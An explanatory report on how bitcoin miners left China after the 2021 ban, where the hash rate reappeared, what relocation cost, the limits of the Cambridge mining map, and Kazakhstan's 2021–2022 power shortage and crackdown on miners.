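# Bitcoin miners in lenient jurisdictions: the 2021 exodus from China and the crackdowns that followed

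## How bitcoin mining works and why it can move

Bitcoin is a digital currency that no central bank issues. Thousands of computers around the world keep identical copies of its payment record, and owners of specialised machines compete to add new entries because each success earns them new bitcoins. This competition is called mining, and its main running cost is electricity. In early 2021 roughly half of the world's bitcoin mining took place in China. The Chinese government banned it that year, and within months owners had moved machines to Kazakhstan, Russia, the United States and several smaller hosts, often to places with cheap power and little official scrutiny. Several of those governments later cut off the miners' electricity, or raided, taxed, licensed or banned them.

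Both the speed of that move and its cost follow from how the machines earn their money.

### Proof of work and the reward

A mining machine takes a batch of recent payments, called a block, adds a reference to the previous block and a throwaway number, and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The machine keeps trying new throwaway numbers until the output falls below a target, which makes the block valid, and the miner then broadcasts it. A valid block takes an enormous number of tries to find but only a moment to check, so every other computer on the network can confirm that somebody did the work, which is why the scheme is called proof of work.

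The hash rate is the number of guesses per second. Miners measure it in terahashes (trillions) for one machine, petahashes (thousands of terahashes) for a small group and exahashes (millions of terahashes) for the whole network. Modern machines, called ASIC miners, use application-specific integrated circuits, which do only this calculation and cannot run AI models or other general software.

The miner who finds a valid block receives a fixed number of new bitcoins (6.25 in 2021, 3.125 since a scheduled halving in 2024) plus the fees users attach to their payments. In late November 2026, fees added only 0.61% to the value of the new coins, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

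At the difficulty of late November 2026, a 100-terahash machine mining alone would need about 197 years, on average, to find a block. Nearly all miners therefore join a mining pool, a service that combines the hash rate of many users and shares out the income. Each user's machine sends the pool its near misses as evidence of work, and the pool pays in proportion to that work, typically every day. The pool does not need to know who owns the machine or which country it is in, though it sees the internet address the machine connects from.

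### How a shutdown in one country pays miners in another

Bitcoin's software is designed to produce one block every ten minutes on average, however many machines are running. After every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, it compares the time they took with the target time and resets the difficulty, which determines the average number of guesses needed to find a block. That average is the difficulty multiplied by 2³² (about 4.3 billion). In the period that ended on 27 November 2026, the 2,016 blocks took 13.0 days instead of 14, so the software raised the difficulty by 7.61%, which reduced every machine's bitcoin income by 7.08%.

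The arithmetic of a miner's income is short:

daily income in bitcoin = (own hash rate ÷ network hash rate) × 144 blocks × reward per block

For one petahash in late November 2026, the formula gives 1 ÷ 1,038,600 × 144 × 3.125, or 0.000433 bitcoin a day before fees, which matches the figure BTC Mining Markets reports. The formula uses the network hash rate implied by the current difficulty. When a government shuts down the machines in its territory, that rate falls at the next difficulty reset while the 144 blocks and the reward stay the same, so the miners still running earn more.

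Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* that a ban does not reduce the total reward, so it raises the income available to miners everywhere else. That income attracts new machines as well as the idle ones from the country with the ban, until the cost of mining one more unit again equals the revenue from it. Unless the ban permanently lowers the price of bitcoin, they argue, the hash rate should eventually return to its old level.

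This mechanism faced a large test in the summer of 2021, when the network's seven-day average hash rate fell from 190 exahashes per second in May to 69 in June, according to the quarterly report of Hashrate Index (2021), the data service of the mining company Luxor. Because the difficulty lagged behind, blocks took 12.6 minutes on average in June, and the adjustment period then under way lasted 19 days, according to Hashrate Index's *Quebec Doesn't Want Your Hashrate; What About Other Jurisdictions?* (2021). On 3 July the software cut the difficulty by 28%, the largest cut up to then.

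The odds of any single guess depend only on the difficulty, so a machine that stayed plugged in could expect about the same bitcoin income as before until the difficulty was cut on 3 July (fees aside), and about 39% more from then on. A July bulletin from Hashrate Index (2021) described miners who stayed online in June as earning less for the same work, but that was true only of miners as a group, who found fewer blocks. The gain in dollars also depended on the bitcoin price. DSHR's Blog's *Graphing China's Cryptocurrency Crackdown* (2021) quotes an estimate by Kevin Zhang, a former chief mining officer at an American power plant that mines bitcoin, of $29 a day for the latest Bitmain machine after the cut, against $22 before it. Six listed mining companies that Hashrate Index tracked produced about 5,730 bitcoins in the third quarter, up from about 3,360 in the second, though they were also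 adding machines as fast as they could.

So an owner whose machines sat in a Chinese warehouse that July was missing some of the best months miners elsewhere had seen all year.

### What a farm needs from its host

A mining farm is a building or a set of containers full of machines that share a single grid connection. Its size is measured by the electrical power it draws, and a farm that draws 30 megawatts (MW) holds about 10,000 machines of the 2021 generation. Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, a study based on three months of fieldwork, finds that the availability and price of electricity matter most in choosing a site. A mining farm produces the same bitcoins anywhere and, unlike a data centre that stores files or serves web pages, has no customers to consider. Estecahandy sees no constraint on its location apart from profit.

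Miners care about the price they pay for power, which may have little to do with what it costs to produce. Some host jurisdictions have more hydropower than their lines can carry to paying customers. Others price electricity below the cost of supply to help households or factories, and a miner who gets the subsidised tariff is in effect exporting the subsidy.

Besides cheap power, the owner needs a connection large enough to deliver it, which is often harder to find. Estecahandy describes a large farm at Ekibastuz in northern Kazakhstan, close to the country's most powerful generating stations and beside a high-capacity transformer. Southern Kazakhstan had a milder climate but less power, and the old lines from the north could not carry enough to make up the difference. Hashrate Index described a similar bottleneck in North America in the autumn of 2021, when power was plentiful but racks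 and buildings were scarce. Many large miners were putting up warehouses that would not open until the following year.

Customs officers have to let the machines in, and a shipment stuck at the border earns nothing. The internet connection can be modest, since a machine and its pool exchange only short messages, but it has to stay up. Long delays reduce income somewhat because a block that arrives late can lose to a rival's. Finally, the machines have to be safe from seizure. At mid-July 2021 prices of about $62 per terahash for efficient models (Hashrate Index, 2021), a 30 MW farm held about $62 million worth of machines at a single site.

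Many owners of mining machines never run a farm. They use hosting, in which a farm's owner supplies space and electricity for other people's machines. Estecahandy interviewed a sales manager at a large Kazakhstani company who, after the ban, took dozens of calls a day from people in China looking for somewhere to plug in. Hosting also divides the risk between client and farm owner. If the host country's government cracks down on mining, the client can try to get the machines out, which would leave the farm's owner with an empty building.

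Miners who relocate can take their machines, racks, fans and sometimes whole containers, but they leave behind the substation, the power line, the building and any deposit with the utility or the landlord. How much they can move also depends on climate. Containers suit mild places, but in northern Kazakhstan snow gets into them and can quickly ruin the machines, so miners there set up farms in new or converted buildings, which they could not take with them.

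Ibañez and colleagues call the equipment "highly mobile". Ju, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments*, put ASIC miners at the inflexible end of their scale, below the graphics cards that then ran the rival currency Ethereum, because an ASIC has only one use and its owner must physically move it and accept a long stoppage. By their measure of how evenly block production was spread among participants, bitcoin took more than six months to recover from the Chinese ban. Both descriptions can be right, because an ASIC miner works as well in one country as in another but has no other use that could earn money while it is between sites. An owner without a site can only wait or sell, and the summer of 2021 was a bad time to sell because prices for efficient machines fell by 48% from their high to their low.

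### The cost of power and the cost of waiting

A good mining machine in 2021 typically ran at 100 terahashes per second and drew 3 kilowatts, or 72 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. On 17 July 2021, Hashrate Index put mining income at $0.2787 per terahash per day, or $27.87 for this machine. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) gives $25.93 per petahash (1,000 terahashes) per day for 29 November 2026, then a record low, and $19.04 for 6 December. The bitcoin price collapsed between those two dates, and the machine's daily income fell from $2.59 to $1.90.

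| Electricity price per kWh | Power bill per day | Left over per day, 17 July 2021 | Left over per day, 29 Nov 2026 | Left over per day, 6 Dec 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $2.16 | $25.71 | $0.43 | −$0.26 |
| 5 cents | $3.60 | $24.27 | −$1.01 | −$1.70 |
| 10 cents | $7.20 | $20.67 | −$4.61 | −$5.30 |

At the July 2021 rate, six idle weeks cost the owner $1,080 with electricity at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1,019 at 5 cents and $868 at 10 cents. The $1,019 loss was about a sixth of the machine's resale price at the time, and would come to roughly $10 million for a farm of 10,000 such machines. At the rate of 29 November 2026, six idle weeks cost $18 at 3 cents, while at the two higher prices the owner saved money by leaving the machine off. By 6 December, leaving it off saved money at all three prices.

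These calculations assume that the machine would otherwise run around the clock and that income stays level for all six weeks. Income rarely stays level, and two weeks after the July reading, the figure from Hashrate Index (2021) was $0.3654 per terahash. The calculations leave out pool fees, cooling, rent, repairs, freight, import duty and the price of the machine. The 2026 columns also understate the industry's profitability, since they assume a 2021 machine is still in use. Belov calculates that a current model, the Antminer S21 XP, could still cover its electricity on 6 December at up to about 5.9 cents.

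The comparison shows that cheap power does not always decide where miners go. In July 2021 the example machine would have covered its power bill even at 38 cents per kWh. Choosing a 3-cent host over a 10-cent host saved its owner $5 a day, while having no host cost more than $20 a day. The owner therefore had good reason to take the first connection on offer and ask few questions about permits or how long the machine could stay. Five years later the network was about ten times larger and the block reward half as big, and the same machine broke even at 3.6 cents in late November and 2.6 cents a week later. At such margins a small rise in the tariff or a new tax is enough to shut it down.

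### The Cambridge mining map and its limits

Nobody keeps a register of mining machines, so most statements about how much mining a country hosts are based on one source, the mining map of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. The centre persuaded a few large pools to sort their users by internet address and report each country's share of their hash rate. It never saw the addresses. It combined the pools' reports and applied the resulting percentages to the entire network, month by month from September 2019.

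The method assumes that an internet address shows where a machine is and that the participating pools resemble the rest. The second assumption is shaky because the sample covered only 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate, and all of its pools were Chinese at first. In February 2021 the centre added Foundry, a pool with mostly American users. The map shows China's share falling from 75% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded* (2021) points out that adding Foundry may account for part of the drop.

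The first assumption fails when miners hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) or proxy, which passes their connection through another computer so that the pool receives that computer's address. The map shows China's share as zero in July and August 2021 and 22.29% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden farms in a month. It considers it more likely that many Chinese miners never stopped, hid behind foreign addresses at first, and later felt safe enough to use local ones. The map is similarly distorted for Germany and Ireland, which it shows with 3.06% and 1.97% of the world total, although the Centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

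Because the shares must add up to 100%, Chinese machines using foreign IP addresses inflated other countries' shares. The summer 2021 figures for the new host countries, such as Kazakhstan's 18.1% in August, may therefore be too high. A country's share can also fall while its mining grows. Canada's fell from 9.55% to 6.48% between August 2021 and January 2022, although its hash rate rose slightly.

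Cambridge's public country series ends in January 2022, before most of the crackdowns. Later figures rely on weaker or less open data. Ibañez and colleagues start from the last Cambridge month, set China's share at 15%, halve Kazakhstan's, and spread the difference over the other countries. They then correct the result using a list of known farms from company filings, news reports and social media. Because China's 15% is an input to their model, it isn't evidence of how much mining survived there. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) draws on a survey of 49 firms with nearly 48% of the world's hash rate, but unlicensed farms are unlikely to have responded.

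The most regular successor is a commercial quarterly estimate by Hashrate Index. For the last quarter of 2025, Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts the United States at 37.8% of global hashrate, Russia at 15.5%, China at 14.1% and Paraguay at 3.9%. By the third quarter of 2026, poor income was still pushing machines offline and investors were moving money from mining to AI, according to Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

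## China: the 2021 ban and where the machines went

Before the ban, many Chinese miners moved their machines every year. In the dry months they ran on coal power in Xinjiang, in the north-west, and in the wet season they moved south to Sichuan, where hydropower was plentiful and cheaper. The evidence for this migration was anecdotal until Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, measured it from the pool data behind the Cambridge map. During 2020 Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the wet season to 61.1% at its peak, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

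The central government neither licensed the industry nor stopped it. In *The Looming Threat of China*, Kaiser, Jurado and Ledger (2018) describe the official position as ambiguous. Regulators worried about crime, speculation and money leaving the country, but they avoided tight controls until 2017, when they imposed them on currency exchanges. Provincial officials could hardly have overlooked the mining farms, since a large one draws tens of megawatts from the local grid, and they closed most of them within weeks of the 2021 order. This suggests that officials tolerated the farms through neglect, but it doesn't show that miners paid them or received promises from them.

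Some owners left China before the ban. Between September 2019 and April 2021, China's share of mining on the Cambridge map fell to 46%, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8% and Kazakhstan's from 1.4% to 8.2%. Bit Digital, a mining company listed in New York, began shipping machines out of China in 2020 because it expected a crackdown. Others stayed. *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in 'Great Mining Migration'* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) quotes an executive at Poolin, a large pool with long-standing operations in China, who said the risk of a crackdown had always been "in the back of our heads" but had never seemed pressing.

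### The orders of May to September 2021

On 21 May 2021 Vice Premier Liu He called for a clampdown on bitcoin mining and trading at a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet. Provincial governments carried out the closures, and Xinjiang was the first to put pressure on its miners. On 18 June Sichuan's planning commission and energy office announced they would investigate and shut down mining operations, and Yunnan and Inner Mongolia took similar steps, according to the investment magazine fDi Intelligence. The Sichuan order came early in the rainy season, when miners normally arrived. The authorities also told banks and payment platforms in June to stop supporting cryptocurrency transactions.

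In late September the central bank and nine other agencies, including the public security authorities, made all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Most visible mining farms had already been shut down for three months, so the notice mattered more to anyone still mining in secret, who now had no lawful way to sell the coins inside China.

China imposed the ban in stages, so studies date it differently. Ju and colleagues use 15 May, six days before the State Council meeting, because bitcoin's hash rate peaked that day.

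### Finance, coal or capital flight

Liu He cited social and financial risks, Lau (2021) reports in *China's crackdown raises the profile of the crypto mining hub next door*. The central bank gave similar reasons in September, which CryptoRank lists as financial crime and a growing risk to the financial system. Ostroff and Yu instead note that the crackdown came as the government was setting ambitious goals for cutting coal use.

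Capital flight is a narrower version of the financial explanation. A miner in China pays for electricity in yuan and receives an asset that sells for dollars abroad, so mining offers a way around the limits on taking money out of the country. Kaiser and colleagues record that, years before the ban, Chinese regulators were worried about evasion of those limits.

Concern about coal emissions could explain the closures in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, but it doesn't explain well those in Sichuan and Yunnan, where miners used hydropower. The financial motives apply to every farm whatever its source of power, as would a general drive to save electricity. The breadth of the ban therefore suggests that finance was the main motive, though energy targets may have affected when the government acted.

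The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites research suggesting that the 2021 ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint, because miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. In a model of later bans, Ibañez and colleagues estimate that closing Xinjiang's bitcoin mines would cut the network's emissions by 3.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while closing Sichuan's would add 1.7 million. But emissions from a coal plant in Kazakhstan don't count towards China's national total, so even a ban that raised world emissions could have helped the government meet its own targets.

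### How far the hash rate fell

Published estimates of the fall in hashrate vary widely. In *Geographic shift*, Rauchs (2021) puts the June drop at 38%. Ju and colleagues find a fall of 51% from the mid-May peak to the low point, and the seven-day averages from Hashrate Index imply 64%. The lowest daily figure was 57.47 exahashes per second, on 27 June.

The figures differ mainly in their start and end dates and in how many days they average. Analysts infer the network's hash rate from the number of blocks miners find. A normal day brings only 144 blocks, so luck typically shifts a daily estimate by about 8%, and by more when blocks are scarce. Single-day lows therefore exaggerate the decline. Even so, falls of 51% or 64% are larger than China's 46% share on the Cambridge map in April. Either the map understated Chinese mining or some machines elsewhere stopped at the same time.

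The hash rate took about six months to recover. It was back to 193.64 exahashes per second on 21 December 2021, close to its level before the ban, and reached a new high of 248.11 in February 2022.

The best figure for China's share of Bitcoin mining on the eve of the ban is 46%, but other sources give higher figures. Ju and colleagues use about 75%, which matches the Cambridge figure for September 2019 but not the one for 2021. Ostroff and Yu give two-thirds, without a date. Kaiser and colleagues' 74%, from 2018, is the share of hash rate in pools whose managers were in China, and those pools also served miners in other countries.

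### Where the hash rate reappeared

The table gives the Cambridge shares before, during and after the shutdown. A dash means that the sources used here give no figure.

| Share of world hash rate | April 2021 | June 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 34.3% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 21.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 8.8% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
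| Russia | 6.8% | – | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Canada | – | just under 6% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Iran | 4.6% | – | 3.1% | 0.1% |

The August column overstates the migration because it credits hidden Chinese machines to other countries. The error can be roughly estimated from other Cambridge figures, which imply a world total of about 121 exahashes in August and 137 in September. In September, 30.5 exahashes reappeared in China, so the total recorded elsewhere must have fallen by about 14.5, even though Kazakhstan was still growing. Unless farms outside China closed on that scale, those 14.5 exahashes were already in China in August, and its true share that month was at least 12%. The doubtful entries for Germany and Ireland accounted for another 11 exahashes in August.

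Relocated Chinese machines did not account for all the gains. American hash rate had already risen from 15.74 exahashes in January 2021 to 26.18 in June, and it reached 42.74 in August and 70.97 the following January. Fred Thiel, chief executive of the American mining company Marathon, told The Information that the company would add 100,000 machines in a year. At 100 terahashes each, those would supply 10 exahashes.

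The best-known count of machines comes from a Financial Times investigation of November 2021. According to fDi Intelligence's summary, 14 of the world's biggest mining companies had moved more than two million machines from China to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia. That number is hard to reconcile with the hash rate. Two million good 2021 machines would produce 200 exahashes, more than the whole network's May peak of 190. If China had 46% of that peak, and every Chinese machine was among the two million, they would have averaged only about 44 terahashes each. That average is possible, because many Chinese machines were old and slow. But some owners sold their machines and others never stopped mining, which leaves too few for 14 companies to have moved two million. The count may include new machines shipped from Chinese factories, and it is a more reliable sign of the scale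 of the trade than of how much hash rate moved.

### What it cost to leave

Electricity was a small part of the cost. Lau reports that Xive, a hosting company in Kazakhstan, had raised its fee from 4.2 to 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour that spring. At 4.6 cents, the previous section's example machine cost $3.31 a day to run and earned about $28 a day in mid-July.

Getting a machine to its new site cost far more. Pandemic bottlenecks had sharply raised freight prices, and owners had to choose between fast, expensive air freight and slow ships. The machines break easily if shaken. Many came out of rural or industrial sites dirty and rusty, and a warehouse business in Shenzhen cleaned, tested, repaired and repacked them before loading them onto planes. The United States also charged a 25% tariff on computers from China. On a machine worth $6,200, roughly the resale price in July, the tariff was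 $1,550, about what the machine would have earned in two months after electricity costs at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Kazakhstan borders China, and operators there could get an exemption from import taxes.

Bit Digital had started early and could pay international logistics firms, but it still had 9,484 machines in Sichuan on 30 June. It hoped to have them all in North America by the end of September. If every machine had matched the example machine, the company would have lost about $230,000 for each day they stood idle at July's rate, and less if some were older models. Smaller owners had worse prospects. Compute North, an American hosting company, received more requests from Chinese miners than it had room for, and its chief executive told Ostroff and Yu that large firms with existing American partners were much better placed. Thiel saw some Chinese miners sell their machines second-hand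 instead of moving them.

### Whether bans end mining or move it

The global hash rate recovered by December 2021, which is the clearest evidence that a national ban doesn't reduce world mining for long. The recovery is weaker evidence that machines moved out of China, because new machines in Texas would restore the total just as well as old ones from Sichuan.

Much of the research on where mining goes after a ban assumes the answer. Ibañez and colleagues calculate emissions after a hypothetical ban by setting a country's hash rate to zero and distributing it among all other countries in proportion to their existing hash rates. They prefer this rule because miners' existing choices reflect local prices, laws and risks that a model would miss. When they assume the ban removes only half the country's mining, the effect roughly halves. In an earlier study by Sang and colleagues, which they review,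 a Chinese ban lowered emissions by 0.2% under proportional sharing but raised them by 4.4% when miners went wherever electricity prices and shipping made relocation most profitable.

The 2021 figures offer a rough test of the proportional rule. If China's 46% had spread in proportion to other countries' April shares, the United States would have had 31% of the world total, Kazakhstan 15%, Russia 13% and Iran 9%. The August shares were 35%, 18%, 11% and 3%, so the rule did fairly well except for Iran. It had failed by January 2022, when the United States had 48% of the mining outside China, Kazakhstan 17%, Russia 6% and Iran almost none. The first destination was often temporary, and over a few months miners and investors favoured the United States far more than their earlier choices would have predicted.

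The proportional model also underestimates how long the move took. Ibañez and colleagues allow two months for relocation, which they call conservative because it exceeds Sang and colleagues' upper estimate of 55 days. Bit Digital's last machines took more than three months, and the network as a whole took six.

Ju and colleagues inferred the slow recovery in the spread of bitcoin's block production from a comparison with Ethereum. They subtracted Ethereum's change after the ban from bitcoin's and found a relative loss for bitcoin equivalent to a drop from about 12.9 equally sized producers to 11.2. They attribute the gap to the difference in hardware.

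Ju and colleagues' data identify who produced each block, often a pool, but not where the machines were. Bitcoin also lost twice as large a fraction of its hash rate as Ethereum did, which could explain the gap between them without any difference in hardware. When the researchers control for the size of each loss, their estimate barely changes. But with only two currencies, the control is an exact combination of variables already in the equation, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The study provides good evidence that the disruption was long, but weaker evidence of what caused it.

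### Mining's return to China

The 30.5 exahashes that reappeared in September 2021 were the first sign that some miners were still operating in China despite the ban. Cambridge's researchers describe miners who used off-grid electricity and split their machines among small, scattered sites. Four years later, miners were operating more openly. Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report, describes individuals and companies mining with cheap electricity in energy-rich provinces where data centre construction had also boomed. It cites an estimate by the data firm CryptoQuant that China had 15% to 20% of the world's mining capacity. Luxor's estimate for the same quarter was lower, at 14.1%, or about 145 exahashes.

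By October 2025 there were rumours of police raids in Xinjiang, according to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025). In mid-December Kong Jianping of the chip company Nano Labs wrote that the network had lost about 100 exahashes in a day and that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. Harper (2025) reported in *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* that several industry sources had confirmed a loss of up to 100 exahashes. Unnamed miners cited by ForkLog estimated that 200,000 to 400,000 machines had been seized or switched off.

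The larger claims are probably wrong. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked them against the hash rate reported by individual pools. It found that Foundry and Luxor, two pools serving mainly North American miners, accounted for about 200 exahashes of the dip, and it put the Chinese loss at about 20. The claimed loss of 100 exahashes from 1,300 MW also looks doubtful because every machine would have had to be about as efficient as the Antminer S21 XP, which is unlikely for a hidden fleet. Luxor's estimate of China's hash rate fell by only 25 exahashes, to 120, between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

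The newest estimate of China's hash rate, for the third quarter of 2026, is 115 exahashes per second, or 12.2% of the world total. Philpot blames enforcement in Xinjiang for an 8% fall over the year, and China was the only one of the three largest mining countries whose hash rate fell over that period. The latest quarter gives less support to that explanation, because China's hash rate fell by about 4% while the whole network's fell by 6.3%.

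How well the ban has worked depends on the measure. China's share of world mining is about a quarter of what it was in April 2021. But its hash rate is now 115 exahashes, up from the roughly 75 that the Cambridge figures imply for January 2021, before the ban. The change in electricity use is harder to estimate, because newer machines do more than twice as many calculations with the same power. Mining in China used at least 2,200 MW in January 2021, if the average machine was no more efficient than a good 2021 model. Today's hash rate would need about 1,500 MW on S21 XPs and about 3,500 MW on 2021 machines, so electricity use may have fallen a lot or not at all.

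The central government and the provinces, acting together, could close an industry of this size within weeks. Keeping it closed has proved harder, partly because miners can hide from a pool's map by using a foreign internet address. But even the 20 exahashes that TheEnergyMag thinks went offline in December 2025 would have drawn about 270 MW on the most efficient machines, as much as nine 30 MW farms, and whoever sold that electricity would have seen it on the meter. Mining at that scale therefore also needs a local power supplier willing to keep selling, and a ban from the capital does not remove the supplier's surplus electricity.

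## Kazakhstan, 2021–2022: arrival, power shortage and raids

At the start of 2021 Kazakhstan still generated more electricity than it used. Miners leaving China that summer helped make it the world's second-largest host of Bitcoin mining. By September KEGOC, the state company that runs the national grid, was rationing their power, and in January 2022 it cut them off. Inspectors and police then closed more than a hundred mining farms, several linked to the family and allies of the former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev.

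### Surplus coal power and the first farms

Kazakhstan's surplus electricity was left over from Soviet industry. The north-east has huge coal deposits with power stations beside them, and many of the factories that once used the electricity closed after 1991. Industrial mining farms appeared there in 2017. Estecahandy interviewed Denis Rusinovich, who helped a company called Genesis develop 280 MW of mining at three sites, and a manager at Enegix. Enegix started at about the same time and became the country's largest hosting company. Pulitzer Center's *Bitcoin Mining Was Booming in Kazakhstan. Then It Was Gone* (2023) follows the two founders of Xive, a wholesaler of Chinese goods and an importer of restaurant kitchens, who knew nothing about the business when they bought a few machines in 2017. At a conference in Tbilisi the next year, they told Chinese miners what they paid for electricity,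 and they spent the next three years building farms.

The state capped electricity prices, but how little miners paid is uncertain. The Pulitzer Center article gives $0.0023 per kilowatt-hour for some of them. A tax of 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour on mining was worth exactly that in 2021, so the figure is probably the tax rather than the electricity price. A better-documented price comes from Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Депутатский запрос* (2022), a written inquiry to the government in which three members of parliament complained about a farm at the Shardara hydropower plant. The farm paid 11 tenge (about 2.5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, while households and public bodies paid 15 to 25 tenge.

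Kazakh law placed few requirements on miners. *On approval of the Rules for informing about digital mining activities* (2020), issued by Kazakhstan's Ministry of Digital Development, required them to notify the ministry of their activities. Officials called those who did so "white" miners and the unlicensed ones "grey". Miners had no legal way to exchange bitcoin for ordinary money in Kazakhstan, so companies such as Enegix hosted machines for foreign clients, and the coins went straight to wallets abroad. About 100 mining businesses registered with Astana Hub, a state technology park whose tax breaks covered data centres, and imported their transformers, cables and clients' machines duty-free. Two former officials said that nobody in government had expected miners to use the scheme.

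In 2020 President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called for $1.2 billion of investment in the industry within five years, according to the Rest of World report *It's a mess* (Bisenov and Tobin, 2022). By November 2021 he was complaining that "we practically do not see financial returns", according to *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021). The 1-tenge tax was introduced by a law of June 2021, according to PwC's *A tax on digital mining has been introduced in Kazakhstan* (2021), but took effect only in January 2022. Registered miners drew about 700 MW, so it would have raised roughly $14 million a year. A government report cited by McGregor had forecast $1.5 billion in taxes over five years, or $300 million a year, so the government stood to lose far less revenue than it had once expected from miners if it cut them off when electricity ran short.

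### The summer of 2021

Even the smallest operators got calls from China. M., a businesswoman who owned several farms of less than 5 MW in the south, told Estecahandy that investors with no mining experience called to offer millions of dollars. An importer in the capital bought "a huge amount" of machines from Chinese owners who could no longer run them, and quickly found local buyers. Enegix had just opened a 180 MW farm at Ekibastuz, with room for more than 50,000 machines. In July it gave all the remaining space to Bitmain, the Chinese mining-machine manufacturer, according to CoinDesk (2021).

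Rauchs reported that Kazakhstan's share of the network rose from 8.2% in April to 18.1% in August, but mining there grew by less than this suggests because the network had shrunk. The April share comes to about 16 exahashes at the May peak of 190, and the August share comes to about 22 on the smaller network. Hidden Chinese machines may account for some of this rise of roughly 40%. The extra six exahashes would have needed about 190 MW on good 2021 machines and perhaps three times as much on old ones.

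### A surplus in the north and a shortage in the south

Soviet planners connected northern Kazakhstan's power grid to Russia and southern Kazakhstan's to Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. The weak lines between the two halves came later. The growth figures in the table come from KEGOC, as reported by Estecahandy, and compare the first ten months of 2021 with the same period in 2020.

| Zone | Growth in electricity use | Supply | Typical mining |
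|---|---|---|---|
| North | 5.7% | Surplus; most of the coal plants | Large farms in solid buildings |
| South | 11.6% | Shortage; depends on the north | Smaller farms, often in containers |
| West | 7.5% | Historically a separate grid | Mostly at gas fields, off the public grid |

The forecast for that winter left the south with no reserve. Qazaq Green (2021), a Kazakh energy outlet, put peak demand there at 4,350 MW, which would take all 2,250 MW of local generation and all 2,100 MW that the lines from the north could carry. Even this supply assumed that the large Zhambyl power station, which had fuel problems, would run four units. KEGOC expected to buy another 400 MW from Russia, at peak prices, to keep the system in balance.

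A farm therefore did far more harm in the south than beside a coal plant in Ekibastuz, but nobody had planned for this. The members of parliament complained that farms had gone up "chaotically", with no limit on their total size, because energy companies had assured the government for years that the country had a large surplus of electricity. They cited the Shardara farm, which took 8 MW from a hydropower plant in one of the regions short of power.

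### The autumn power limits and the reported 95% cut

Almaty, the largest city, had a total blackout in mid-July. In September KEGOC began to cut off some miners, mainly in the south, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021). On 15 October KEGOC announced wider rationing after breakdowns at three large coal plants cut supply by 1,000 MW. By November households also had rolling power cuts, according to the Parliament of Kazakhstan's *Депутатский запрос* (2021).

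In late October, Tully (2021) reported in Fortune's *There's a rolling global disaster with Bitcoin* that Kazakhstan was cutting the electricity available to miners by 95%, from about 2,000 gigawatt-hours to 100. But the energy ministry's draft order, dated 1 October, would have limited only new farms, to 1 MW each and 100 MW in total, for two years. The miners CoinDesk interviewed agreed that existing farms were exempt, and the minister confirmed this on 10 November. The error may have started with CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan to Limit Power for Crypto Mining to 100 MW Nationwide* (2021), which described the 100 MW as a limit for the whole industry. Officials thought all miners were using roughly 2,000 MW, so a limit of 100 MW would have been a 95% cut, and the megawatts would then have been misreported as gigawatt-hours. In late January 2022 the limit was still a proposal.

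Power rationing did the most damage, but it affected miners very unevenly. Enegix lost power for four to six hours a day at peak times, while two anonymous miners told CoinDesk they had faced no forced shutdowns. BTC KZ's large farm at Ekibastuz stopped on 13 October and was still idle the following March, drawing 1% of its normal power to keep the equipment from freezing. Xive closed its southern farm in November, and its co-founder blamed "country risk".

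Officials kept reassuring registered miners. In October Tokayev told the energy ministry to let them operate without further restrictions. On 10 November the energy minister said KEGOC would not disconnect lawful farms as long as they did not endanger the country's energy security, a condition reported by CoinDesk (2021). The miners also trusted their long-term power contracts, which people familiar with the approval process thought the government would find extremely hard to undo. Eleven weeks after the minister's statement, KEGOC cancelled their deliveries without changing the contracts.

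### How much of the shortage miners caused

Officials blamed mining for a jump in electricity demand of 8% in 2021, or 1,000 to 1,200 MW, compared with normal growth of 1% or 2% a year. Some of that growth would have happened anyway. Demand also rose by 7.5% in the west, where most miners burned gas at the wells and did not use the public grid, so something besides mining was raising it. The exodus from China explains only part of mining's contribution. The energy minister dated the surge from the beginning of the year, months before China's ban, and the miners who arrived by August would have needed only a few hundred megawatts.

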